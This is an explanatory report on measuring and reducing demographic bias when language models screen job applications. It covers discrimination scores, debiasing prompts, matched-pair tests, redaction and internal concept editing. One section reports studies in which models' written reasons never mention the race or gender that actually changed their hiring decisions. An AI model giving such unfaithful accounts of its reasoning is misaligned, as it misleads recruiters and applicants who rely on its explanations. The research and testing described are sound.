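Designers of earlier decision software had to choose a statistical definition of fairness, such as equal approval rates for two groups, and then alter the algorithm to meet it. Ganguli and colleagues gave their models no definition and did not tell them how bias would be measured. They suggest that large models can respond to a prompt asking them to be "unbiased" without a definition because they can follow instructions and have already learned concepts such as stereotyping from human writing. That writing contains many examples of prejudice and some of people identifying and correcting it.

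The results fit this account. Moral self-correction appeared only in models of 22 billion parameters or more, and on the stereotype and admission tests it generally grew with size and training. In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) later found the ability in Phi-3, a model of 3.8 billion parameters whose developers had trained it carefully for safety. Phi-3 outperformed Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters on the stereotype questions, so training can make up for size. In the smaller models, a specific request to avoid gender stereotypes about an occupation worked better than a general request not to be biased.

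The same study also tested the opposite instruction, to give biased answers. The Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters complied, and did worse on every task than with no instruction. So the ability to follow instructions, which makes a debiasing prompt work, can also make a model's answers more biased.

If the prompt doesn't define "fair", the definition is left to the model. In the pronoun test, one sentence could produce either neutral pronouns or pronouns that mirrored the labour market, and Ganguli and colleagues took no position on which was better. The firm might want two applicants with the same qualifications to get the same recommendation, or it might want men and women to get interviews at the same rate. If the men and women who apply differ in experience, the firm may not be able to have both. It has to choose a definition before it can test whether the prompt worked,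 even if the prompt doesn't include one.

### The discrimination score

A matched-pair test is the usual way to check whether a model treats similar applicants alike. The firm gives the model two applications that are identical except for a protected characteristic and compares the answers. The discrimination score measures the difference.

Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the favourable answer, here "interview". The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that. If *p*₁ is the probability for the group of interest and *p*₀ the probability for a baseline group, all else equal, then

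discrimination score = ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)].

A score of zero means no difference, a positive score means the model favours the group over the baseline, and a negative score means it disfavours the group.

Plain percentages would be simpler, but they hide discrimination when the baseline is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose the model recommends an interview for a man with a probability of 60% and for an otherwise identical woman with 55%. The score is 0.201 − 0.405, or about −0.20. For a stronger pair of applications, the probabilities might be 90% and 88%, a drop of only two points. The score is still about −0.20, because the woman's odds are about 19% lower than the man's in both pairs.

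Adding a score to the baseline's log odds gives new log odds, which can be converted back into a probability. At a baseline of 50%, the log odds are zero, so a score of +1.0 gives e/(1 + e), or 73%. The table shows what two scores mean at different baselines.

| Baseline probability | With a score of +0.15 | With a score of +1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 23% |
| 50% | 54% | 73% |
| 90% | 91% | 96% |

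For borderline applicants, a score of 0.15 means the model recommends about 54% of the favoured group against 50% of the baseline group, even though the score can look like zero on a chart. Given 1,000 applications, each of which it would recommend half the time for the baseline group, the model would make about 37 more recommendations if the same applications came from the favoured group.

Calculating the score requires the model's probabilities, which not every provider reveals. The firm can estimate them by submitting each application many times and counting the answers. If a model gives the same answer every time, the estimated log odds are infinite, so the firm has to compare the rates directly.

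### Seventy decisions put to Claude 2.0

The score comes from a second Anthropic study, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted to cover many possible uses of a language model before anyone adopted them, so they had a language model generate 96 kinds of decision and write a question for each, with blanks for the person's age, race and gender. They discarded the flawed ones and kept 70, which ranged from job offers, loans and visas to organ transplants and going on a date. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. Human raters gave a sample of the questions an average of 4.76 out of 5 for quality.

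They then filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages (20 to 100), three genders and five racial groups. That makes 135 people for each of the 70 questions, or 9,450 prompts. In a typical prompt, a firm asks whether to offer a job to a young accountant with glowing references but little experience. The instructions for writing the questions specified cases that leaned towards "yes" with some reasons against, which means a small bias could change the answer.

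For each prompt the researchers recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes" and converted it to log odds. They then had to separate the effect of, say, being 80 years old from the fact that some questions attract more approvals than others. They used a mixed-effects model, which is a form of regression:

***y*** = *X****β*** + *Z****u*** + ***ε***

***y*** contains the log odds for all the prompts. *X* records each person's age, gender and race, and ***β*** contains the average effect of each characteristic across all the questions. *Z* records which question each prompt contains, and ***u*** contains each question's general approval level and its departures from the average effects. Age might, for example, lower approval more in one kind of decision than in another. ***ε*** is the remaining variation. The baseline is a 60-year-old white man, so the entries in ***β*** are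 discrimination scores relative to him. Because every question appeared with every combination of characteristics, averaging the differences in log odds gave nearly the same results. A firm with a similarly complete set of test cases could do that in a spreadsheet.

With no debiasing prompt, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over the baseline, and disfavoured people over 60. Tamkin and colleagues speculated that the people who rated replies during training may have had different preferences from the average American, or that the model may have over-generalised from training meant to counter racism and sexism.

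The researchers also replaced the stated race and gender with names and pronouns that suggested them. The scores became smaller but mostly stayed positive, and for Black people the difference was no longer statistically significant. However, human raters identified the intended race of only 58% of the Black names and the intended gender of 39% of the non-binary ones, so some of the decline may have occurred only because the model had less information about race and gender.

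When the researchers rewrote the questions in other styles, the direction of the bias stayed the same but its size changed. An anxious, emotional style increased it, and a formal bulleted list reduced it. The scores varied about as much between question styles as between debiasing prompts. Before adding a debiasing prompt, the firm could try giving the model each application as a plain list of facts.

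### The prompts that worked best

Tamkin and colleagues tried about ten debiasing prompts. Some said that it was "really important" for demographic characteristics not to influence the decision, repeating "really" up to four times. One rejected affirmative action. Others asked the model to reason first about avoiding bias, and one of these added that the model tended to favour groups that had suffered discrimination in the past.

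Two prompts gave the best combination of low discrimination and little change to the decisions. One asked the model not to discriminate for or against historically disadvantaged groups and warned of legal consequences. The other said that the full profile was included only because of a technical quirk and that using protected characteristics was not legal, then asked the model to imagine a version of the profile without them. With either prompt, the average score across seven characteristics was about 0.15, and the new decisions correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones. An average can hide a larger score for one group, especially if a negative score for age offsets positive scores for race and gender.

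The experiment does not show which part of the prompt produced the result. Both prompts mention the law, but the one that threatens legal consequences also mentions discrimination in both directions, which a plain request does not. A firm that copies only the legal sentence may not get the same result.

Tamkin and colleagues describe such prompts as a dial for controlling discrimination, but they do not consider success on their test enough to justify using a model for high-stakes decisions. They tested paragraph-long descriptions instead of full CVs, and they did not test whether combinations of characteristics, such as being an older Black woman, have effects beyond the sum of their separate effects.

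### What a correlation of 0.92 leaves open

The researchers reported the correlation because a model can get a low discrimination score without making useful decisions. For example, a model that answers "yes" to everybody scores zero. A high correlation rules this out, since it means that applicants who did well without the prompt mostly still do well with it.

A high correlation with the original decisions does not show that the new decisions are good. The 70 questions are hypothetical and have no agreed answers, so Tamkin and colleagues could compare the new decisions only with the original ones. If the firm's model overvalues famous universities, a prompt that preserves this fault will produce a higher correlation than one that removes it. The original decisions also contain the discrimination that the prompt is meant to remove. A correlation of exactly one would mean that the prompt had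 left that pattern in place, so the ideal value is below one by an unknown amount.

Correlation is also unaffected by a change that applies equally to everyone. If a prompt added 2 to every applicant's log odds, the correlation between the old and new log odds would be 1, and the discrimination scores would not change. But an applicant who had a 50% chance of an interview would now have an 88% chance, and the recruiter would receive many more recommendations.

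*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) adapted 65 of Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios and added a version of each that did not mention race or gender. The model's decision on that version is a better standard of comparison because the model has no information about the person's race or gender. The study then measured, in log odds, how far the same model's answers moved from that decision when the scenario included this information.

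| Prompt | Average distance, GPT-4.1 | Average distance, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing prompt | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Decide as if you did not know | 9.24 | 5.46 |

The prompts reduced some of the gaps between groups, but every prompt moved the answers further from the blinded decision. To see how both can happen, suppose the blinded log odds are 0, and the model gives +0.5 to a woman and −0.5 to a man with the same qualifications. The gap is 1, and each answer is 0.5 away from the blinded one. If a debiasing prompt moves both to +2, the gap disappears, but each answer is now 2 away. In the experiment, asking the models to decide as if race and gender were unknown made them much more likely to answer "yes", particularly where the blinded answer was "no".

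The distances somewhat exaggerate the practical effect. Moving from 99.9% to 99.99% is a change of 2.3 in log odds but would rarely alter a decision. The results still cast doubt on imagined removal, which was part of one of the two best prompts in the earlier study. The technique is meant to elicit the decision the model would have made without knowing the group, but the model can give answers that vary less by group and still not match that decision.

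Christian and Mazor found that giving the model its own blinded answer worked much better. They let it send a question to a fresh copy of itself that had not seen the race or gender. When they supplied the answer to a properly redacted question, both models mostly followed it, and the differences between groups were no longer significant. The models rarely consulted a copy on their own. GPT-4.1 did so in 35% of cases when told to decide as if it did not know the race or gender, and in almost none when told only not to discriminate. The firm can instead delete the name, age and sex from each application itself and run the redacted version, although other details may still reveal them.

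To judge a prompt, the firm needs to run the model on the same past applications with and without the prompt, and compare at least three measurements: the discrimination score, the share of applicants it recommends, and the model's accuracy against answers that experienced recruiters have agreed on. The correlation with the model's earlier decisions could warn the firm that something has changed, but it can't replace the accuracy measurement.

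### Asking the model to revise its answer

If one request is not enough, the operator can show the model its own answer and ask for a better one. *Thinking Fair and Slow* (Furniturewala, Jandial and colleagues, 2024) compared several structured prompts on four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. The simplest was a prefix, a sentence before the task that either described the text as unbiased or gave the model the role of an unbiased person. In self-refinement, the model received its first output and a request to rewrite it without discrimination. Implication prompting added a step before the rewrite, in which the model spelled out what its first output implied.

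With implication prompting, the firm's model might first recommend rejecting an applicant because a career break suggests a lack of commitment. When asked for the implication, it writes that people who take time off to care for relatives are less committed to their work. It then receives both the recommendation and the implication, and writes a new recommendation.

StereoSet, one of the study's tests, gives each sentence a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical ending, such as a boy at school being "rowdy" or "calm". The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns the stereotypical ending a higher probability, so 50 is ideal. The averages below cover the four models and use each prompt's instruction wording unless the table names the role.

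| Prompt | Average stereotype score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.0 |
| Instruction prefix | 66.6 |
| Role prefix | 65.2 |
| Self-refinement, one round | 60.6 |
| Self-refinement, two rounds | 60.4 |
| Implication prompting | 60.0 |

The instruction prefix made the score slightly worse in all four models. One round of revision helped, and a second added almost nothing. Furniturewala and colleagues conclude that implication prompting was best across their tests, but on this one it beat ordinary revision by less than a point. On another test, which compares how respectfully a model writes about different groups, all nine prompts widened the average gap in Llama 2. Results from small models that complete sentences are a poor guide to what a current model would do with a job application. The firm's tests should include a version without any debiasing prompt, because a prompt that sounds harmless can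 make the results worse.

### Why repeated revision settles

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, examined a model's internals to find out why further rounds of self-correction stop making a difference. They worked mainly with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and repeated a self-correction instruction for several rounds. On multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, performance reached its best level in the first round and stayed there. Performance at making a text less toxic took about six rounds to stabilize.

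Their explanation has two steps. First, the instruction activates a moral concept in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. For toxicity, the researchers tested this by training a simple classifier to recognise toxic language and measuring how closely the hidden states matched the direction the classifier had learned. Second, the activated concept makes the model less uncertain. Its probabilities concentrate on one option, or its sentences vary less in meaning from one attempt to the next. Once the uncertainty is low enough, repeating the instruction changes little.

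In the toxicity task, the change in the concept measure between two rounds predicted whether uncertainty would rise or fall about 83% of the time. This supports the link between the steps by showing that the concept measure and uncertainty move together, but it does not show that one causes the other. The account also fits the small gain from a second revision in the StereoSet results. Since the firm's model chooses between two options, the firm should probably expect most of the benefit from the first request and spend its money on testing instead of extra rounds.

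An answer that has stopped changing may still be wrong. A run of good instructions also doesn't protect the model from a bad one. When Liu and colleagues inserted an immoral instruction in the second, fifth and eighth rounds, the hidden states moved sharply towards toxicity each time.

### Correct answers without a correct diagnosis

*Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models often failed to recognize a stereotype even after successfully correcting their answer. In the cases where a model had corrected itself, the researchers asked it whether the text contained a stereotype about a particular group. The models were right in 67% of the gender cases, 65% of the age cases and 63% of the nationality cases. Random guessing would have been right half the time, since the question was yes-or-no.

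An earlier study, *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), found a similar split in Mistral 7B. On ambiguous questions about age, repeated requests to avoid stereotypes raised the model's accuracy from 59% to 87%, and requests with reasoning raised it to 99%. But in four of the six bias categories examined, self-correction made the model worse at naming the stereotyped group.

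Both studies attribute this to shortcuts. A model may have learned that a request to avoid stereotypes usually goes with a certain kind of answer, and can produce that answer without working out what was wrong with the alternative. The right answer to the ambiguous questions is always some form of "unknown", so a model that simply associates "unbiased" with "unknown" could get a perfect score on them. The evidence comes from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may diagnose stereotypes much better. But the firm cannot assume that the model has identified the problem because it corrected its recommendation, or that a recommendation is fair because it follows a fluent paragraph about avoiding bias. To check, the firm has to change the characteristic in the application and see whether the recommendation changes too.

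## Testing the prompt on realistic cases

A debiasing prompt can work on short, invented cases and fail on real ones. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that anti-bias prompts left almost no racial gap in simple tests like those of Tamkin and colleagues. When the researchers added details that a real employer would include, gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared under the same prompts. The firm therefore has to test its prompt on its own applications, using the full text it will send to the model in daily use.

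### Building the pairs

1. Collect past applications for similar posts, including borderline ones. If the model would interview nearly everyone, few answers can change.
2. Assemble the full production prompt, with the job description, any text about the company, the answer format and any limit on the number of interviews.
3. Remove existing clues to the characteristic from each application, then make two versions that differ only in name and pronouns. Use many names for each group, because a name can also suggest class, age or nationality.
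4. Make another set of pairs without names that differ in an indirect cue, such as a college, a language or a student society.
5. Submit every version separately, once with the debiasing prompt and once without it.
6. Submit some unchanged applications twice, to learn how often the model changes its answer for no reason.
7. Count the pairs with different answers, separately for each direction, and the share of all applications that the model recommends.

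If the firm tries ten prompts and keeps the best, some of that prompt's success will be luck. The firm should set aside some of the applications and test the chosen prompt on those.

### How many pairs the firm needs

Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the first group's version gets an interview, and *c* the number in which only the second group's does. Among *n* pairs, the gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes/no answers, shows whether chance could easily explain it:

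χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*).

Suppose 200 of 2,000 pairs get different answers, 120 in one direction and 80 in the other. The gap is 2 points and χ² is 39²/200, or 7.6. The threshold at the 5% level is 3.84, so this gap is statistically significant.

To plan the test, let *D* be the share of pairs with different answers and *d* the true gap. The standard error of the measured gap is about √(*D*/*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level, *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for *n* gives

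*n* ≈ 7.85*D*/*d*².

If 10% of pairs get different answers and the gap is 2 points, this is 7.85 × 0.10/0.0004, or about 2,000 pairs.

| Pairs with different answers | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 980 | 250 |
| 10% | 7,900 | 2,000 | 490 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 980 |

It is reasonable to assume that 10% of pairs get different answers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 pairs through each of 14 models, and between about 2% and 15% of the pairs got different answers. With one pair from each of its 1,000 applications, the firm could reliably detect a gap of 2.8 points. It can make several pairs from one application, but these are not independent. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job advert and accounted for the dependence by resampling whole adverts when they calculated the uncertainty.

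Showing that the prompt reduced the gap by 2 points could take about twice as many pairs, because the gaps with and without the prompt are both uncertain. A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the gap is zero. With 2,000 pairs, if the two answers differ in 10% of them, the margin of error is about 1.4 points either way.

The requests themselves are cheap. Testing 2,000 pairs with and without the prompt takes 8,000 requests. At the prices that *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) reports for screening CVs, they would cost about $6 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and $77 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

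### What company details did to the gaps

Karvonen and Marks changed the names and pronouns on just over 100 real résumés of IT workers to suggest that the candidates were Black or white and male or female. They then asked each model whether to interview the candidate, using each of four anti-bias prompts. One reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another was Tamkin and colleagues' warning about legal consequences. A third told the model to check for hidden assumptions, such as a requirement that the job does not need. The longest set out principles of equal opportunity over several paragraphs and warned that favouring any race replaces one bias with another.

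For the realistic version, the researchers added an employer's name, a description of the company's culture from its public careers page and, in some cases, the job's location. The table gives the average gap over the four prompts, in percentage points. A positive figure means the model favoured Black candidates.

| Model | Simple test | With Meta's company details |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
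| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Part of the increase occurs because Mistral recommended 87% of candidates in the simple test but only 40% with Meta's details, and the same bias shifts percentages less when they are near 0% or 100%. But its discrimination score also rose from about 0.17 to 0.49, so the details increased the bias itself.

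No prompt was safest for every model. The legal reminder left a racial gap of 1.3 points in GPT-4o but 14.4 in Mistral. With Tamkin and colleagues' warning, the gap was 4.1 points in Mistral and 10.8 in Gemini. Each of these figures comes from only 220 to 240 pairs, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 6 points if 10% of pairs differ, so small differences between prompts are weak evidence that one works better than another. Because every condition included an anti-bias prompt, the experiment shows that gaps remained despite the prompts, but not how large they would have been without them.

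Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer helped at first. With Meta's details, the average racial gaps in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-4o were between 0.2 and 3.8 points. The gaps rose to between 4.6 and 7.7 points when the researchers told the models that they could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants and should accept only those in roughly the top 10% of the profession. With the prompt about hidden assumptions, GPT-4o accepted 6.3% of the white candidates and 12.6% of the Black ones, a gap of only 6.3 points, but the Black candidates were twice as likely to get an interview. A firm that interviews few people should look at the ratio as well as the difference.

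Wherever the added details produced a substantial gap, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but they stayed about as large when that language was deleted.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender as a basis for a decision. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its longer reasoning mode, changed its decision when the candidate's name and pronouns were changed. They found no acknowledgment of this in any of the reasoning.

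In one example, the model received the same military résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It called Williams's skills transferable and recommended an interview, but it rejected Baker, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found similar cases with an automated search across seven models. In hiring decisions, the hidden effects of race and gender were mostly 3 to 5 points, again in favour of Black and female candidates. In a test on loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12% of the answers where the decision changed. Models do sometimes give the characteristic as a reason, but the search excluded those cases by design. A model's explanation may therefore reveal a bias, but the firm can't rely on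 it to do so.

This limits what a recruiter can learn from the reasons, however carefully they read them. Suppose the model rejects Baker for his military background. The recruiter checks the file, confirms the background, and approves the rejection. Every statement in the advice is true. To notice the problem, the recruiter would have to know that the model excused the same background in someone else, and real applicants rarely have identical files. Reading the reasons can expose an invented certificate, but the firm needs matched pairs to find this kind of bias.

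### Prompts that backfired

Some fairness prompts did more harm than good in two small models. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on short profiles of job applicants, changing only the name to suggest an Asian, Black, Latino or white person. The paper's bias score is the standard deviation of the four yes/no decisions for each profile, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. Zero means equal treatment and 50 is the maximum. Changes in acceptance are in percentage points.

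| Prompt | Gemma: bias score | Gemma: acceptance | Llama: bias score | Llama: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | | 26.8 | |
| Do not discriminate | 20.3 | −20.3 | 1.8 | +29.6 |
| Do not discriminate, it is illegal and unethical | 20.6 | −36.0 | 1.3 | +29.7 |
| It is very important that race has no influence | 0.0 | −64.4 | 0.6 | +30.3 |

The plain request more than doubled Gemma's bias. The third prompt reduced it to zero, but only because Gemma rejected everybody. Llama's bias scores were low because it accepted almost everybody. Current models follow instructions far better than these two, so they are less likely to reject everybody, but checking the acceptance rate takes no extra work.

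*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested prompts with a statement about diversity and fairness, a request for reasons, or both. It used 120 résumés and older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. None of these prompts reduced bias consistently, and asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. The models hired women more often than men with the same résumé, but most models offered women slightly less pay, so a firm that also uses a model to suggest salaries has to test those suggestions separately.

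Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested the request for reasons on 18 newer models. In direct comparisons between résumés, the average difference between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points. Some models improved and others got worse, and the overall change was not statistically significant. Such prompts may still work with some models, but success with one model is weak evidence that a prompt will work with another.

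### Which groups the models favour

The studies differ on who benefits. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended white candidates 2.1 points more often than Black candidates with the same profile. The 13 later models either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

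Alignment training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave, may explain part of this change. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that this training made models more likely to hire women and Black candidates but less likely to hire disabled candidates. Developers may have overcorrected for the best-known prejudices and focused less on others. A firm that tests only race and gender could miss the group that its model treats worst.

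But the 2024 Gemma model that Nguyen and Tan tested favoured white and Asian applicants, so release date alone does not explain which groups a model favours. Tan and colleagues used résumés from Singapore, with languages and hobbies in place of names, and found that models favoured Chinese and white men over Malay and Indian candidates. These studies differ in their models, groups and cues, and a preference for Black over white Americans does not show how a model ranks Malay and Chinese Singaporeans.

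The wording of the job advert can also change the size and direction of a model's bias. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. Women scored 0.13 points lower than men when the advert used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 0.42 points higher when it used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". White candidates scored 1.3 points lower than Black candidates when adverts stressed diversity, but the difference almost disappeared when adverts stressed cultural fit and tradition. The firm should therefore repeat the test when it writes a substantially different advert, even if the model and the debiasing prompt stay the same.

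### Models from late 2026

Ul Haq and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on 572 CVs and 11 job descriptions. The models rated each CV against seven fixed criteria, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Adding a line with the candidate's gender, ethnicity or region of origin, or a name that suggested one of these, produced no statistically significant gap in the scores. With this many CVs, the test would probably have detected an average gap of more than about a point.

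The newer models did better than the 2025 models did in Karvonen and Marks's realistic test, but their task was easier in one respect, because a fixed list of criteria leaves less room for bias than a single yes/no answer. Ul Haq and colleagues did not compare debiasing prompts, and they used only two names for most groups.

Chance affected the shortlists more than candidates' identities did. When the researchers ran the same CVs seven times, GPT-6 Luna's shortlist lost an average of 30% of the five strongest candidates for each job in any one run, and GPT-6.1 Sol's lost 18%. Changing a candidate's identity removed 25% to 50% of the shortlisted candidates with Luna and 4% to 15% with Sol, mostly no more than a rerun would remove. Without the repeated runs, the researchers could have mistaken this instability for discrimination. Averaging several runs for each application would make the firm's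 shortlist less arbitrary and small biases easier to detect.

### Removing identifying details

Redaction, the removal of names, pronouns, photographs and dates of birth, takes little effort and works with any model, but other details may still reveal an applicant's group.

Karvonen and Marks tested this by adding one line to anonymous résumés, listing the candidate as a member of a college's alumni network. They used two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two with mostly white students, Georgetown and Emory. With Meta's company details and the anti-bias prompts, all four open models they tested favoured candidates from the Black colleges, by averages of 2.3 to 7.6 points. The colleges also differ in prestige and region, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, so race probably explains much of it.

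Tan and colleagues wrote 100 résumés without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups in Singapore. Models identified the candidate's ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. They inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages, and gender from a combination of the other details, none of which was decisive alone. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, so real applications will usually reveal less.

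Even the way an applicant writes can affect the result. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) gave seven models pairs of interview answers with the same content, one with phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps". The cautious answers scored 2.6 out of 5 on average and the confident ones 3.3. Women use such phrases more than men, but only slightly in one study they cite, which found 22.1 per 1,000 words for women and 20.3 for men. The penalty would therefore create only a small gap between average men and women, though it could badly hurt an individual of either sex who writes cautiously.

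The firm can't delete everything that hints at an applicant's group. Spanish may be essential for one post and irrelevant to another, and a degree is hard to assess without knowing the college. A sensible rule is to remove details the recruiter would not use to judge applicants for the post, then test the remaining cues with matched pairs.

### Editing the model's internal representation

A firm that runs a model on its own computers can change the model's internal computations. Each layer, or stage of processing, produces a list of numbers called a hidden state for each piece of text. Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing to find the pattern in those numbers associated with race or gender and hold it at a neutral value.

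1. Feed the model many short texts that differ in the person's race. At each layer, average the lists of numbers for the Black group and for the white group. Call the averages ***r***₁ and ***r***₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each entry by its standard deviation so that naturally large numbers don't dominate. Rescale the result to length one. This list, ***u***, is the direction that separates the groups.
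3. Find where each group's average lies along the direction, and take the midpoint: *m* = ½(***r***₁·***u*** + ***r***₂·***u***).
4. When the model reads a real application, move each list of numbers ***v*** to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest unchanged: ***v***′ = ***v*** − (***v***·***u*** − *m*)***u***.

For example, if the two groups average 3 and 1 along the direction, the midpoint is 2, and applications at 2.8 and 1.3 both move to 2. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer and for every piece of text. They found the directions using Tamkin and colleagues' short scenarios, so the résumés tested whether the method carries over to new material.

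The table shows the four open models with Meta's company details and the anti-bias prompts, before and after the edit. The last column gives the change in score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Racial gap (points) | Acceptance rate | MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 40% → 33% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 54% → 67% | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 83% → 87% | −1.1 |
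| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 80% → 79% | −0.5 |

Across all tests, the average gap after editing was usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. Results for individual prompts varied more, and one showed a gender gap of 5.4 points. The edit was still far more reliable than prompting alone.

The edit also made Gemma-3 12B more lenient towards both groups. The model had accepted 48% of white and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and it accepted 67% of both afterwards. Karvonen and Marks had no agreed right answers for the résumés, and a general knowledge exam doesn't test whether the edited model still picks good candidates.

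Nguyen and Tan got a weaker result when they used a different method to find the part of the model that represents race and averaged out the differences there. This reduced Gemma 2B's bias by 37% to 57%, but it could fail when they changed the format of the prompt. Their models were also much smaller, so it is unclear whether model size or the method explains the difference.

Removing a characteristic more completely may also remove useful information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested ways of changing the gender represented inside Llama 2 7B. A new classifier could recover the original gender 78% of the time from the untouched model, 89% to 99% of the time after simpler methods, and 63% of the time after a more thorough one. The more thorough method also lowered accuracy in identifying the person's profession by 6.7 points, and a recruiter would want the model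 to retain that information.

The main obstacle to editing a model is access, since the firm needs the weights and someone with the skill to change them. A customer who sends applications to GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet can't see or change its weights, and has to rely on redaction and a prompt, tested together on the same pairs.

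## Choosing who controls the debiasing prompt and when it is used

Once the firm has tested a debiasing prompt, it has to decide where the prompt goes and who may change it. It has four main options.

| Placement | Who controls the wording | What the recruiter sees | Whose bias it could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The firm | Only the resulting advice | The model's |
| Adjustable setting | The recruiter, within limits the firm sets | The setting and the advice | The model's |
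| Follow-up question | The recruiter | The first answer and the revised one | The model's, if the recruiter asks |
| Check on a draft | The firm | Comments on the recruiter's own decision | The recruiter's |

A hypothetical job application shows how they differ. A 58-year-old bookkeeper applies for a job that requires knowledge of a particular payroll program, and the second page of her CV lists a recent certificate in it. Without a debiasing prompt, the model recommends rejecting her on the grounds that she may find it hard to adapt to new software.

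### Fixed in the system prompt

The firm can add a sentence to the system prompt that tells the model not to make assumptions based on age. The model then gets the same instruction for every applicant, and the instruction takes effect before the recruiter reads any advice, so a biased first answer cannot anchor the recruiter. If the prompt works, the model takes the certificate into account and recommends an interview.

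But the prompt might remove only the remark about software. If the model still rejects the bookkeeper and now cites "limited recent experience", the recruiter is worse off, because the crude remark was a warning sign. A badly worded prompt also affects all 1,000 applications. In tests by Rotar and colleagues, telling a model to be fair improved fairness by up to 74%, but the model sometimes over-promoted particular groups.

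The firm also does not control everything the model reads. The developer's instructions take priority over the firm's, and a software supplier may add others. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that each organisation usually sees only the part it wrote. A firm that discovers a bias may be unable to tell whether its own prompt caused it.

Neumann and colleagues also tested whether the position of information matters. They told six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in either the system prompt or the user's message, that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians or socialists. Each model then described all 50 groups, and a classifier scored how negative each description was. For each group, the researchers took the difference between the most and least negative descriptions given to different users, and averaged these differences. The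 table shows how much larger the average was when the information was in the system prompt.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |

When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When the user's message gave the same information, it described them neutrally. In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as allocating an organ for transplant. In five of the six models, the rankings differed more from the model's usual ones when the user's identity was in the system prompt.

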